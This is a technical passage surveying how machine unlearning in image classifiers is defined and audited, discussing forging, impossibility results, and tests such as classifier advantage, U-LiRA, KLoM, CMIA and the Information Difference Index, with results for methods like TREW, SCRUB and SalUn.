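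An even weaker standard requires only that someone *could* have obtained the network without the deleted data. Even the original model, with nothing removed, would pass, because someone could guess its parameters. The MNIST networks of Baumhauer and colleagues had about 40,000 parameters of 32 bits each, so a uniformly random guess would produce a particular network with a probability of about 1 in 2^1,270,000. Reasonable training algorithms produce a very different distribution, in which some networks are far more likely than others. Baumhauer and colleagues conclude that an informal definition should require that the model could have been obtained "with reasonable likelihood". That likelihood is defined only for a specified training algorithm.

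Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show another way, besides guessing, to reach the same parameters without the deleted data. Gradient descent averages the updates from all the examples in a batch, so two different batches can produce almost the same update. A developer can therefore go through the training record and replace every batch that contained a deleted example with one that produces nearly the same update. The network is unchanged, but it now has a plausible training record in which the example never appears. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, not for the parameters they produce. Baumhauer and colleagues' definitions are consistent with this, since they compare the distributions that two procedures generate.

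Forging the removal of a whole class would be harder. In the CIFAR-10 networks of the 2020 audit, the features that feed the last layer are never negative. Under plain gradient descent, the weights in the airplane row of W can therefore only rise when the network trains on an airplane and only fall when it trains on any other image, so no batch of other images can produce the same weight update as a batch of airplanes.

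### Procedures that cannot match retraining

Some unlearning procedures cannot reproduce the result of retraining, even when the recipe for the reference models is clear. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) studies local procedures, which use only gradients computed on the data to be forgotten. One example is gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to increase the loss on those data.

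Their proof concerns linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, end with different parameters, and then undergo the same gradient ascent. In a version with one parameter w and a loss of (w − y)² on the forgotten example, each step adds 2η(w − y) to w, where η is the step size. The gap between the two models' parameters therefore grows by a factor of 1 + 2η per step. With η = 0.05, a gap of 0.2 becomes about 2.2 after 25 steps, so no single target can be within 1 of both models.

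Yu and colleagues prove that, in the general case, the gap between the models' predictions eventually grows exponentially, so after enough steps at most one of them can be close to the retrained model they share. They found a similar dependence on order in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in sequence, varied the position of the dataset to be forgotten, and then applied the same unlearning procedure. The resulting change in accuracy on a mathematics test varied with the order by more than 20 percentage points.

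Yu and colleagues' theorem excludes procedures that use the retained data, procedures that modify the original training to make later deletion easier, and certified procedures that rely on stronger assumptions or access. It does not cover fine-tuning on the remaining classes, which uses retained data, or linear filtration, which uses images of those classes and no gradients. It also depends on training in stages, whereas image classifiers often train on one shuffled dataset.

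The theorem shows that one local procedure cannot bring two models with different histories to the same target. This result concerns distance from retraining, not what remains of the deleted data. It therefore does not establish the broader account in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026), that a model always keeps a "permanent footprint" of the deleted data unless unlearning retraces every step of the original training.

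Using the same target for both histories is also a choice. If the reference models repeat the original order of training, each history has its own target, and the two unlearned models may differ by as much as their targets do. Gradient ascent would still fail once the gap between its two models grew large enough, but a small difference would no longer prove failure. The recipe for the reference models should therefore specify the order of training.

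Radić and colleagues study a related obstacle that faces any procedure given only the trained model and the examples to forget. Suppose a learning algorithm sets a threshold at the smallest positive example. Datasets with positive examples at 2, 5 and 9 and at 2, 8 and 9 both produce a threshold of 2. Retraining without the example at 2 gives a threshold of 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. A procedure given only the original threshold and the deleted example cannot determine which answer is right. This obstacle depends on the learning algorithm, since a model that stored its whole training set would contain the missing information.

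Even if a procedure faces such an obstacle, a high classifier advantage still measures a real difference from retraining. To reduce that difference, the developer may need access to the retained data or a different way of training the original model.

### Closer to the reference or to the original

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* proposes comparing groups of unlearned, reference and original networks to avoid rejecting valid retraining. An unlearning method fails the test if its networks are significantly closer to the original networks than to the reference ones.

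Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015) introduced the test in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models* to decide which of two generative models produced samples more like real data. For unlearning, the auditor measures the squared maximum mean discrepancy between unlearned and reference models, subtracts the one between unlearned and original models, and divides the difference by its standard error. Both discrepancies use the same sample of unlearned models, so the standard error must allow for their correlation. A result above 1.645 counts as failure at the 5 per cent level.

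The following table compares the rejection rates of this test with those of the earlier hockey-stick test.

| Networks | Hockey-stick test, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained for half the epochs | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained with larger batches | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Random labelling | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.1 | 1.0 |

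Fine-tuning continues training on the remaining data. Pruning removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the deleted images, and selective synaptic dampening weakens parameters that matter more for those images than for the rest. Both groups of retrained networks passed the three-sample test, as they should. Among the approximate methods, only random labelling passed. Ribero cautions that the experiment used simplified versions of these methods, so the results do not establish a ranking of the methods as developers would use them.

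Unlearned models can pass the test and still differ greatly from the reference models. If their total variation distance is 0.4 from the reference models and 0.6 from the originals, a test based on this distance would pass them because they are closer to the reference models. Yet the best classifier could still tell them from the reference models with 70 per cent accuracy. Models at distances of 0.02 from the reference models and 0.01 from the originals would fail if the test had enough data to detect the gap, although the best classifier would be right only 51 per cent of the time. Distances this small are most likely when the deleted data hardly affected the original model, as with ten random images. An auditor should therefore report the distances as well as the verdict.

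The test also favours the developer, because its null hypothesis is that unlearning worked. An auditor can reverse this, as in an equivalence test, and require significant evidence that the unlearned models are closer to the reference models than to the original models. Either version needs independent samples, so the original models in the comparison should not be the ones that the developer turned into unlearned models.

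Unlike deleting ten random images, removing a class changes the number of outputs a reference model has. An original CIFAR-10 model has ten outputs and a reference model has nine, so the auditor must convert their predictions to a common form. Two ways of converting them can lead to opposite verdicts.

- **Drop the removed class's logit from the original model.** The "original" in the comparison is then the model after output-unit deletion. Deletion therefore has a distance of zero from the original and cannot come out closer to the reference models. If the auditor uses probabilities, the same applies to normalization, which gives the same probabilities as deletion. With raw logits, normalization might pass.
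- **Give the removed class a probability of zero in the unlearned and reference models.** The original model's softmax always gives that class a probability above zero, so the original has a total variation distance of 1 from both other groups. Any unlearned model whose predictions overlap at all with those of the reference models is then closer to them. Even plain deletion would almost certainly pass.

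The first option is more useful because it shows whether a method did more than remove an output. It also works with classifier advantage, since all three groups then produce predictions with nine entries.

### What to fix in advance

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that researchers should call a method "unlearning" only if they judge it against retraining with a precisely specified set of data left out. Their paper concerns language models, but its definition of approximate unlearning applies equally to class removal. The definition requires choosing a training procedure, a distance and a tolerance. Changing any of these after seeing the scores can change the verdict, so an auditor should settle all three in advance.

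1. **The training recipe.** This includes the architecture, optimiser, batch size, learning-rate schedule, order of training and stopping rule. The auditor should also state whether the reference models match the original in epochs or in updates.
2. **The data used to choose the recipe.** If the developer tuned the learning rate on all ten classes, the removed class may have influenced the reference models through that choice. Tuning again on nine classes avoids this, but may produce a different recipe.
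3. **Steps after training.** If the unlearning procedure includes general steps such as extra fine-tuning, the auditor should decide whether the reference models go through them too.
4. **Acceptable alternatives.** A developer might reasonably have retrained with another batch size, and the auditor should list such recipes before the audit.
5. **The comparison with the original model, if there is one.** The auditor needs to choose the common output form, the distance and which side bears the burden of proof.

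*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* suggests testing whether the unlearned models match the results of at least one possible retraining recipe, but describes a practical test of this as an open problem. Testing against a short, fixed list of recipes is much easier. The auditor runs a separate test for each recipe and rejects the unlearning procedure only if every test rejects it. If the unlearned models match one recipe, that recipe's test wrongly rejects them at most 5 per cent of the time, so the combined test does too. But each added recipe requires another batch of networks and gives a poor procedure another chance to pass.

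The auditor must also decide how many original models to train. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) removed whole classes from ResNet-18 networks. For each removed class, they used 75 original models and ran each unlearning method ten times on every original. The results usually varied more between originals than between repeated runs on the same original or between retrained networks.

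If σ₁² is the variance due to the original model and σ₂² the variance due to the unlearning run, the average over I originals with J runs each has variance

(σ₁² + σ₂² / J) / I.

Increasing J reduces only the second term. For accuracy on the removed class after unlearning with UNSIR, Lanyon and colleagues found an average variance of about 38.6 squared percentage points between originals and 22.9 between runs on the same original. Ten runs on one original would therefore give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, while one run on each of ten originals would give 2.5. But training each network took about 1,000 seconds on average in these experiments, while unlearning a class with UNSIR and evaluating the result took 25 seconds.

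## Differences that single predictions hide, and tests of recent class-removal methods

The distinguishing classifier in the 2020 audit receives only one list of logits at a time. The auditor trains it separately for each class, but it never receives the image that produced the logits, or two outputs from the same network together. Unlearned and reference models can therefore differ in ways that no classifier of this kind could detect, however well the auditor chooses the reference models and trains the classifier.

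Suppose the test set contains two pictures of automobiles, A and B. Every reference model labels A a truck and B a ship, and every unlearned model does the reverse. Both kinds of model give each label half the time, so a classifier that sees only the labels has an advantage of 0. An auditor who also knows which picture received the label can always tell which kind of model produced it.

### Two answers from one network

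A classifier that sees only one prediction can miss a difference between unlearned and reference models, even when it knows which picture the prediction is for. Suppose instead that half the reference models predict "truck" for both pictures and the other half predict "ship" for both. Each unlearned model predicts "truck" for one picture and "ship" for the other, and which picture gets which label is random.

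| Answers to A and B | Reference models | Unlearned models |
|---|---|---|
| Truck, truck | 0.5 | 0 |
| Truck, ship | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ship, truck | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ship, ship | 0.5 | 0 |

Half the models of each kind label A a truck, and the same is true of B, so the best possible advantage is 0 on A, on B and on the pooled predictions. But an auditor who sees both of a model's predictions has an advantage of 1, because the two labels always agree if it is a reference model and always differ if it is an unlearned one.

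If A and B were the only possible inputs, and each label always came with the same logits, these unlearned models would satisfy weak unlearning exactly. Weak unlearning compares logits on one random input and places no condition on how a network's outputs on different inputs are related. A stricter standard would require unlearned and reference models to have the same joint distribution of outputs on every finite list of images. This standard still concerns only outputs, and anyone who can query a model repeatedly can look for violations of it.

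Repeated queries also make small differences easier to detect. Suppose reference models label any given automobile a truck with probability 0.6 and unlearned models do so with probability 0.5, independently for each image. An auditor who sees one answer has an advantage of 0.1. With 100 answers from the same model, an auditor who guesses "reference" whenever at least 56 of them are "truck" has an advantage of about 0.69. A real network's answers are correlated, which usually makes the gain smaller. Even so, an outsider may be able to tell the models apart using many predictions when the score on single predictions is low.

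To test for such differences directly, an auditor can show every network the same images and give the classifier all of a network's outputs as one input. With nine logits for each of 1,000 images, each input would contain 9,000 numbers, but the 2020 audit had only 140 networks for training its classifiers. Using fewer images or a few summary figures per network would be more practical.

The records of a careful audit already include one such summary, the share of each network's predictions that the classifier labels "unlearned". Suppose the classifier gives this label to every "truck" answer in the example. The average share is then 50 per cent for both kinds of model, so the advantage is 0. But the share is either 0 or 100 per cent for each reference model and exactly 50 per cent for every unlearned model. Comparing the spread of the shares as well as their averages would reveal this difference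 without training another network.

### Tests that hold the image fixed

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, developed a test that makes a separate decision rule for each training example. The test is called U-LiRA because it adapts the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) from membership inference to unlearning.

1. Train a model on data that include the example, unlearn the example, and record the unlearned model's score for it. The score is a rescaled version of the model's confidence in the correct label.
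2. Retrain without the example and record that model's score.
3. Repeat these steps many times and fit a bell curve to each of the two groups of scores.
4. Compute the score of the model under test and guess the group whose curve is higher at that point.

Suppose the unlearned models' curve is centred on 3 and the retrained models' curve on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a score of 2.5, the first curve is about 2.7 times as high as the second, so the attack guesses "unlearned", with an estimated probability of 73 per cent.

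Earlier attacks on unlearning mostly used one rule for all examples. Hayes and colleagues found that tailoring the rule to each example made the attack significantly stronger, and concluded that researchers using the usual attacks had overestimated the protection unlearning gives. Several unlearning methods made some of the deleted examples harder to detect and others easier. Two leading methods also increased leakage for more than half of the training examples that nobody had asked to delete.

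*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) explains why errors vary so much between images. Many methods raise the network's loss on the images to be forgotten, but the developer doesn't know how high the loss on each image would be after retraining. By the time the loss on some images has reached the right value, the loss on others has risen past theirs. If confidence ends up too high on some images and too low on others, the errors can partly cancel in pooled predictions.

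U-LiRA takes a lot of computation because it needs many models for every example. Hayes and colleagues reduced the training by reusing their networks. Georgiev and colleagues report that Hayes's group trained 256 networks on random halves of the data and unlearned 40 different random sets of 20 images from each, for a total of 10,240 unlearning runs. Georgiev and colleagues themselves used 50 networks and 2,000 runs. Reusing networks this way does not reduce training when the task is to remove a whole class, because each original model then has only one set of images to forget.

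The test can also fail to detect bad unlearning. In the usual version of its game, the coin decides whether the attacker gets a deleted image or one the model never saw, and the same unlearned model classifies either. Georgiev and colleagues imagine an unlearning method that returns a network with the same output for every image. The attack would then label every image "unlearned", which is right for the deleted images and wrong for the others, so its accuracy would be 50 per cent, the same as for perfect unlearning. In practice, they brought the attack's accuracy close to 50 per cent with gradient ascent by setting the learning rate so high that the network's accuracy fell by 20 per cent. Classifier advantage does not have this weakness, because the coin in Baumhauer and colleagues' game chooses the model, and a network with constant output is easy to tell apart from a reference model.

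### The KL divergence of margins

Georgiev and colleagues propose a more direct comparison, the KL divergence of margins, or KLoM. The margin measures how far a network's score for the correct class exceeds its scores for the others. For each image, the auditor records the margins of 100 reference models and 100 unlearned models, sorts each group into a histogram of 20 bins, and computes

KLoM = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

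where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of reference and unlearned models in bin i. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two histograms are identical. If the reference models split evenly between two bins and the unlearned models split 90 to 10, KLoM is 0.51.

The measure requires 100 original models, 100 reference models and 100 unlearning runs. Baumhauer and colleagues trained the same number of networks for each dataset, so they could have compared the networks' predictions image by image without more training.

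Pinsker's inequality connects KLoM with classifier advantage. The total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. If the true divergence for an image is 0.02, a classifier that sees only the binned margin on that image can have an advantage of at most 0.1. Once the divergence reaches 2, the bound is no longer informative, because advantage can't exceed 1 anyway.

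Large KLoM values therefore need careful reading. Georgiev and colleagues replace an empty bin's share with 0.00001, which caps KLoM at about 12. In one analysis they treat values below 6 as approaching reasonable unlearning, though they call that threshold arbitrary. But KLoM would be 6 if 58 per cent of the reference models fell in a bin that no unlearned model reached, and the rest shared a single bin with all the unlearned models. A classifier could then reach an advantage of 0.58 on that image.

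A small score needs to be compared with the score between two groups of reference models, because a single network can raise it. If one reference model in 100 falls in a bin with no unlearned models, it adds about 0.07 to the score. Wide bins can lower the score by hiding differences. Georgiev and colleagues clip margins to between −100 and 100. If the 20 bins divide this range evenly, each is 10 units wide, and every network's margin could shift from 1 to 9 without changing the score.

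KLoM must also be measured on more than the deleted images. Georgiev and colleagues tuned several methods to get the lowest KLoM on the images to be forgotten, and then measured accuracy. For one set of 500 CIFAR-10 images, the gradient-ascent setting they selected gave 10.92 per cent accuracy, about the level of guessing, compared with 88.46 per cent for retrained models. They therefore report KLoM separately for deleted, retained and new images, and give the 95th percentile as well as the average, because an average can hide a few badly handled images.

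The correct-class margin can't be computed for a removed class because a reference model has no logit for that class, such as automobile. The auditor could instead use the margin of the truck class or calculate a separate divergence for each remaining logit.

### The efficacy game

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, which Naderloui, Yan and colleagues presented at the 2025 USENIX Security conference, separates two questions that U-LiRA tends to mix. The privacy question is whether an attacker can tell a deleted example from one that the model never saw. The efficacy question is how closely the unlearned model matches a retrained one. In the efficacy game, the adversary compares unlearned and retrained models on the same example, using likelihoods estimated for that example.

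This is the game behind classifier advantage with the image held fixed. It therefore detects a network with constant output, as well as errors that cancel between images. Naderloui and colleagues report higher attack success than existing methods and conclude that earlier evaluations underestimated the privacy risks. The method again requires enough unlearned and retrained models to estimate two distributions for every example.

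This is easier for an auditor than for an outsider. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that evaluation attacks typically assume a powerful attacker with extensive knowledge, often including the network's weights. But U-LiRA, KLoM and the efficacy game all evaluate one answer at a time, so they would find no difference in the example where reference models give matching answers and unlearned models don't.

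### A test built on the nearest class

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues presented the most detailed recent tests of class removal in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The same three researchers describe their experiments in *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram, 2025). Their class membership inference attack, or CMIA, applies the truck detector to unlearned models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* calls an earlier version MIA-NN, for "nearest neighbour".

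1. Find the remaining class that reference models most often give to images of the removed class. For automobiles, this is trucks.
2. Train the detector on the unlearned model's own truck scores for test images of the remaining classes. In effect, it learns a threshold.
3. Apply the threshold to test images of automobiles. The CMIA score is the percentage it accepts as trucks.
4. Compare this percentage with the one for reference models.

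An unlearned model should score the same as reference models, which usually score below 100 per cent, so it can fail by scoring too high as well as too low. Wang and colleagues removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn from a ResNet-18, with three random seeds, and the reference models averaged 95.27 per cent.

The scores can be converted to classifier advantage. Suppose a distinguishing classifier guesses "reference" when the detector accepts an image and "unlearned" when it rejects one. Its advantage is the acceptance rate for reference models minus the rate for unlearned models. After SalUn, a method that modifies only the weights most important to the removed class, the detector accepted 9.62 per cent of images, so the advantage is 0.953 − 0.096 = 0.86.

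Unlike the 2020 classifiers, CMIA uses more than a single prediction. It sets a threshold for each network based on that network's outputs for thousands of other images, so it can detect some differences that do not appear in any one list of logits.

The attack also works without access to the developer's training images. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues randomly split the CIFAR-10 training images into two parts. They trained the original model on one part and gave the other to the attacker, who used it to train a single reference model without automobiles. The detector accepted 83.1 per cent of automobiles for the reference model but only 2.11 per cent for SalUn, an advantage of 0.81. One reference model is enough to show a gap this large, but not a small one.

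### Twelve methods and two tests

Wang and colleagues ran a second test, which they call U-LiRA, on three unlearned and three reference ResNet-18s. They trained a classifier to tell from per-class statistics which kind of network a prediction came from, then tested it on held-out cases. This variant is closer to Baumhauer and colleagues' audit than to the original U-LiRA, so its accuracy converts directly to a classifier advantage.

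The following table shows both tests on the same scale. The CMIA figures are averages over the ten classes.

| Method | How it works | CMIA score (%) | Advantage from CMIA | U-LiRA variant, accuracy (%) | Advantage from U-LiRA variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREW-2R | As TREW, but changes only two layers | 94.67 | 0.01 | 67.72 | 0.35 |
| TREW | Trains towards an imitation of a reference model's probabilities | 95.82 | −0.01 | 71.12 | 0.42 |
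| SCRUB | Pushes predictions on removed images away from the original model's | 10.24 | 0.85 | 71.91 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on the remaining classes | 84.78 | 0.10 | 72.57 | 0.45 |
| SVD | Suppresses features specific to the removed class | 67.19 | 0.28 | 79.30 | 0.59 |
| Boundary unlearning | Shifts the decision boundary | 25.73 | 0.70 | 81.08 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on removed images | 28.15 | 0.67 | 84.47 | 0.69 |
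| L2UL | Uses only the trained model and the removed images | 32.18 | 0.63 | 85.67 | 0.71 |
| SCAR | Copies the original model's knowledge using unrelated images | 71.93 | 0.23 | 92.38 | 0.85 |
| Random labelling | Trains on removed images with random labels | 49.21 | 0.46 | 96.79 | 0.94 |
| SalUn | Changes only the most relevant weights | 9.62 | 0.86 | 97.50 | 0.95 |
| ℓ1-sparse | Prunes weights as part of unlearning | 14.19 | 0.81 | 98.32 | 0.97 |

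Accuracy on the removed class would have revealed almost none of this. It was 0 for SalUn, SCAR, SCRUB and TREW, and 0.32 per cent for TREW-2R. Only gradient ascent, at 14.12 per cent, clearly failed. A conventional membership attack was little better, classifying 96.33 per cent of the removed training images as non-members after SalUn, close to the 100 per cent for reference models. But the classifier in the U-LiRA variant identified the source of a prediction 97.5 per cent of the time.

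The two tests rank the methods in roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.57, but they place SCAR and SCRUB very differently. SCAR's CMIA score is among the closest to retraining, though still 23 points short, yet the U-LiRA variant distinguishes it from retraining almost perfectly. SCRUB has one of the worst CMIA scores but does about as well as TREW in the U-LiRA variant. These CMIA scores probably aren't due to chance in training one network design, since with VGG19, a different design, SCAR scored 69.51 per cent and SCRUB 14.07, against 94.10 for reference models.

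Either test alone would give a misleading ranking of SCAR and SCRUB. Each advantage is a lower bound, so a high advantage on one test outweighs a low advantage on the other. The higher of the two advantages is 0.85 for both methods. Neither method comes close to retraining, and these tests give no reason to prefer one to the other.

SCAR shows how a narrow test can miss a difference. CMIA uses only the score of the nearest class, so a network could give automobiles a realistic truck score and still have the wrong scores for the other eight classes. A classifier given more of the output can use those errors.

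SCRUB's scores are harder to explain, because a classifier that receives all the logits also receives the truck logit. The classifier may have been weak because it was trained on so few networks. Or the difference may show only when a logit is compared with the same network's outputs on other images. Suppose the truck logit on automobiles is 5 in both kinds of model. In reference models it averages 6 on trucks and 0 on other images, so the detector's threshold is about 3 and it accepts the automobiles. In unlearned models it averages 12 on trucks, so the threshold is about 6 and the detector rejects them. CMIA would then separate the two kinds of model perfectly, although a classifier given only an automobile's truck logit would find no difference between them.

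An auditor could combine both tests by giving the distinguishing classifier all the logits and the network's own CMIA threshold. Trained on enough networks, this classifier should do at least as well as either test alone.

The advantages in the table for TREW (0.42), SCRUB (0.44) and fine-tuning (0.45) are too close to rank with the few networks used in the U-LiRA variant. The variant also has no baseline comparing reference networks with each other, so some of TREW-2R's 0.35 may come from ordinary differences between individual networks. Fine-tuning is more clearly flawed because it reduced accuracy on the remaining classes to 85.60 per cent, compared with 94.83 for reference models and 94.28 for TREW.

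The results can't be compared directly with the 0.146 for linear filtration in 2020 either. The 2020 networks were much smaller, and Baumhauer and colleagues found that wider networks were easier to tell apart. Wang and colleagues tested neither linear filtration nor output-unit deletion, so the two sets of scores have no method in common.

### How TREW imitates a reference model

TREW, short for "tilted reweighting", gives the original model a new target for each image of the removed class. It starts with the rescaled probabilities that output-unit deletion would produce and shifts them towards classes that resemble the removed one:

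target(y) = r(y) exp(β s(y)) / Σⱼ r(j) exp(β s(j)),

where r(y) is the rescaled probability of class y, s(y) is its similarity to the removed class, and β sets the strength of the shift. The similarity comes from comparing the rows of W for the two classes. The developer then trains the network for ten more epochs, using these targets for the removed class and the true labels for the rest. Training from scratch took at least 101 epochs.

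The shift is modest at the default setting of β = 10. For automobiles, the factor exp(β s(y)) gives trucks 15 per cent of the total weight, compared with 11 per cent if all nine classes had equal weight. If the other eight classes share the remaining weight equally, the target for trucks rises from 0.5 to about 0.59 for the earlier automobile picture, where deletion gave trucks a probability of 0.5.

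Wang and colleagues prove that some shift helps, provided that reference models assign more probability to similar classes than the rescaled probabilities do. As β rises from zero, the KL divergence from the reference model's probabilities to the target falls, reaches its minimum when both give the same average similarity, and then rises again. The proof does not give the best β, because finding it requires the reference model's probabilities. Experiments on removing the automobile class show that the choice of β matters.

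| β | Accuracy on remaining classes (%) | CMIA score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.35 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 94.37 | 76.1 |
| 10 | 94.28 | 82.1 |
| 15 | 93.78 | 87.8 |
| 20 | 77.67 | 98.6 |
| Reference models | 94.58 | 90.1 |

The score of 98.6 at β = 20 is 8.5 points above the score for reference models, which would help an auditor identify the network, though Wang and colleagues describe it as stronger robustness. The score is closest to that of the reference models at β = 15. Wang and colleagues chose β = 10 as the best balance with accuracy and used it for all datasets.

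The row for β = 0 tests the rescaled probabilities without any shift, which Wang and colleagues had used as the target in the first version of their work. When they fine-tuned the whole network towards this target, an earlier form of the detector accepted 48.6 per cent of automobiles, much as in the later experiment. It accepted 96.9 per cent when they fine-tuned only two layers towards the same target, so the target alone evidently does not determine how the finished network behaves.

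TREW's CMIA score averaged 95.82 per cent over all ten classes, almost the same as the 95.27 for reference models. On automobiles, however, it was 8 points below the reference, so the scores for some other classes must have been above it. Such errors cancel when an auditor averages signed differences. An auditor can avoid this by reporting each class separately or averaging the absolute differences.

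Wang and colleagues tested a version that tries to match individual images more closely by calculating a separate similarity for each one from the network's features, but the results got worse. The CMIA score on automobiles fell from 82.1 to 65.6 per cent. They explain that reference models assign most images of a removed class to the same few neighbouring classes, so adjusting for each image adds variation that retraining doesn't produce.

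Errors also build up when a developer removes several classes one after another. On CIFAR-100, TREW's CMIA score was 96.29 per cent after one removal, averaged 92.31 after five, and fell to 87.07 after ten. Wang and colleagues suggest that each removal disturbs how the network handles previously removed classes. They give no scores for reference models trained without the same sets of classes, so part of the decline could come from having fewer similar classes left.

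Low scores for TREW are less surprising than for other methods, because its target was designed to imitate the outputs of reference models. CMIA measures a tendency towards the nearest class, which the target builds in. The U-LiRA variant is a more independent check, and its classifier still identified the source of TREW's predictions 71 per cent of the time. Neither test examines how the network arrives at its probabilities, and any features that produce the target probabilities satisfy TREW's training objective equally well.

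## Matching outputs when the class is still inside the network

Even a perfect score on every output test does not show that a class has been removed. Baumhauer and colleagues give a counterexample. An operator keeps the original model h unchanged and trains a reference model h′ without the deleted data. The "unlearned" system is the pair (h, h′), and it answers every query with h′. Its logits have the same distribution as a reference model's, so it satisfies weak unlearning and its classifier advantage is zero. Tests that hold the image fixed or combine many answers also detect no difference, because every answer comes from a reference model.

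The pair can even be combined into one ordinary network. Its features are those of both models concatenated, (f(x), f′(x)), and its last layer gives f(x) zero weight. The network then outputs the same logits as h′, but anyone who can read the weights can still use f.

Baumhauer and colleagues argue that a definition of unlearning should hold up even when whoever applies it is not benevolent, such as a company that deletes data only because the law requires it. Weak unlearning does not meet this standard, and they conclude that it is "only applicable when acting in good faith". That condition excludes an operator who deliberately keeps the old model, but an honest operator can still leave much of the class in the network by using a method that changes only the outputs.

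### What linear filtration leaves in the network

Linear filtration changes only the last layer, so all the weights in the layers that extract features stay as they were after training on airplanes. Baumhauer and colleagues acknowledge this "shallowness" and hope for methods that reach deeper layers.

Logits depend on only part of the information in the features. In the CIFAR-10 networks with 256 features, a last layer with nine rows is sensitive to at most nine independent directions in feature space. The features can change along the remaining 247 or more directions without changing any logit.

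After plain output-unit deletion, someone with the weights may be able to rebuild the missing row. If the sum of the rows of the original W stayed small throughout training, as it can under plain gradient descent, the missing row is roughly minus the sum of the remaining nine. This would restore an approximate airplane output without any airplane images.

### Measuring information in the inner layers

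Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, tested how well changing only the last layer performs on common output tests. Their method, head distillation, freezes the feature extraction layers of a ResNet-18 and trains the last layer to match the original model's output with the removed class's logit set to minus infinity. This target gives the same probabilities as output-unit deletion. The method took 6.2 seconds on CIFAR-10. Of the six methods compared, it came closest to retraining on a membership inference attack and second closest on a measure of distance between outputs.

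This result shows that those two tests are weak, but other output tests might still detect the difference. Output-unit deletion had already scored 0.609 under a distinguishing classifier on the smaller networks of 2020.

Jeon and colleagues then tested the networks' internal features. They gave each network a new, random last layer, froze everything else and trained the new layer on a random 2 per cent of the original training data. These 1,000 images would include about 100 of the removed class. With features from reference models, the new layer correctly classified at most 41 per cent of test images of that class. With features from SalUn, random labelling and Bad-T (which uses a deliberately poor model as a teacher), it correctly classified more than 82 per cent.

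Their metric, the Information Difference Index (IDI), applies a similar idea to every layer. It uses mutual information to measure how much a layer's activations reveal about a yes-or-no label for whether the image belongs to the removed class. If a tenth of the images belong to that class, the mutual information can range from 0 to about 0.47 bits.

To estimate it at a given layer, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to that layer, reset the later layers to random values, and train them to separate the removed class from the rest. They do this for the unlearned, reference and original models, and compute

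IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_reference) / Σ (I_original − I_reference),

where I is the estimated mutual information and both sums run over the layers. In an invented network with two layers, suppose the estimates are 0.45 and 0.40 for the original model, 0.40 and 0.25 for the reference model, and 0.44 and 0.34 for the unlearned model. The IDI is then (0.04 + 0.09) / (0.05 + 0.15) = 0.65. A value of 0 matches the reference model, 1 matches the original, and a negative value means that the unlearned model contains less information about the class than the reference model.

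Head distillation has an IDI of 1 because it keeps the original feature extractor. The same must hold for linear filtration. Other methods can come close to retraining on output tests and still differ widely inside. The following results are for removing five classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Method | Accuracy on removed classes (%) | Membership attack success (%) | IDI |
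|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.00 | 9.41 | 0 |
| COLA | 0.00 | 9.95 | 0.040 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 8.24 | 0.102 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 2.43 | 8.84 | 0.239 |
| SCRUB | 0.72 | 7.42 | 0.517 |
| CF-5 | 0.00 | 10.21 | 0.701 |

CF-5 continues training only the last few layers, so the earlier ones unsurprisingly retain the class. Its attack success rate is less than a point from retraining's, though the rate varied between runs (standard deviation 5.33 points). COLA is Jeon and colleagues' own method, designed to remove the kind of information that IDI measures, so its low score is weaker evidence than another method's would be.

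IDI has limits too. Each mutual information estimate is a lower bound that depends on how well the reset layers train. IDI is a ratio of differences between these estimates, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Errors can also cancel when one layer has too much information and another has too little.

A method can also match a retrained network internally but not in its outputs. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB had an IDI of −0.056, close to that of retraining, but it had one of the worst scores on Wang and colleagues' nearest-class test, which used the same dataset and network design.

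### Reference models have useful features too

The 82 per cent for the unlearned models should be compared with the 41 per cent for reference models. A network that never saw an automobile has learned about wheels and windows from trucks, so a new last layer can use its features to recognise many automobiles. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports a similar figure of 45.1 per cent for a linear classifier trained on a reference model's features. Recovering a class from a network's features is therefore evidence that the network trained on that class only to the extent that recovery exceeds what a reference model allows.

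Gao and colleagues draw a different conclusion from these shared features. Since even retraining leaves them in place, they suggest that an unlearning method could outperform retraining by making the class harder to recover. That goal differs from the one in this audit, where a model with less information than the reference model also counts as different from it.

### How equal outputs come apart

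Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* that an unlearned model and a reference model with the same logits on every test image can stop matching after both train for one more step, even if that step changes only the last layer.

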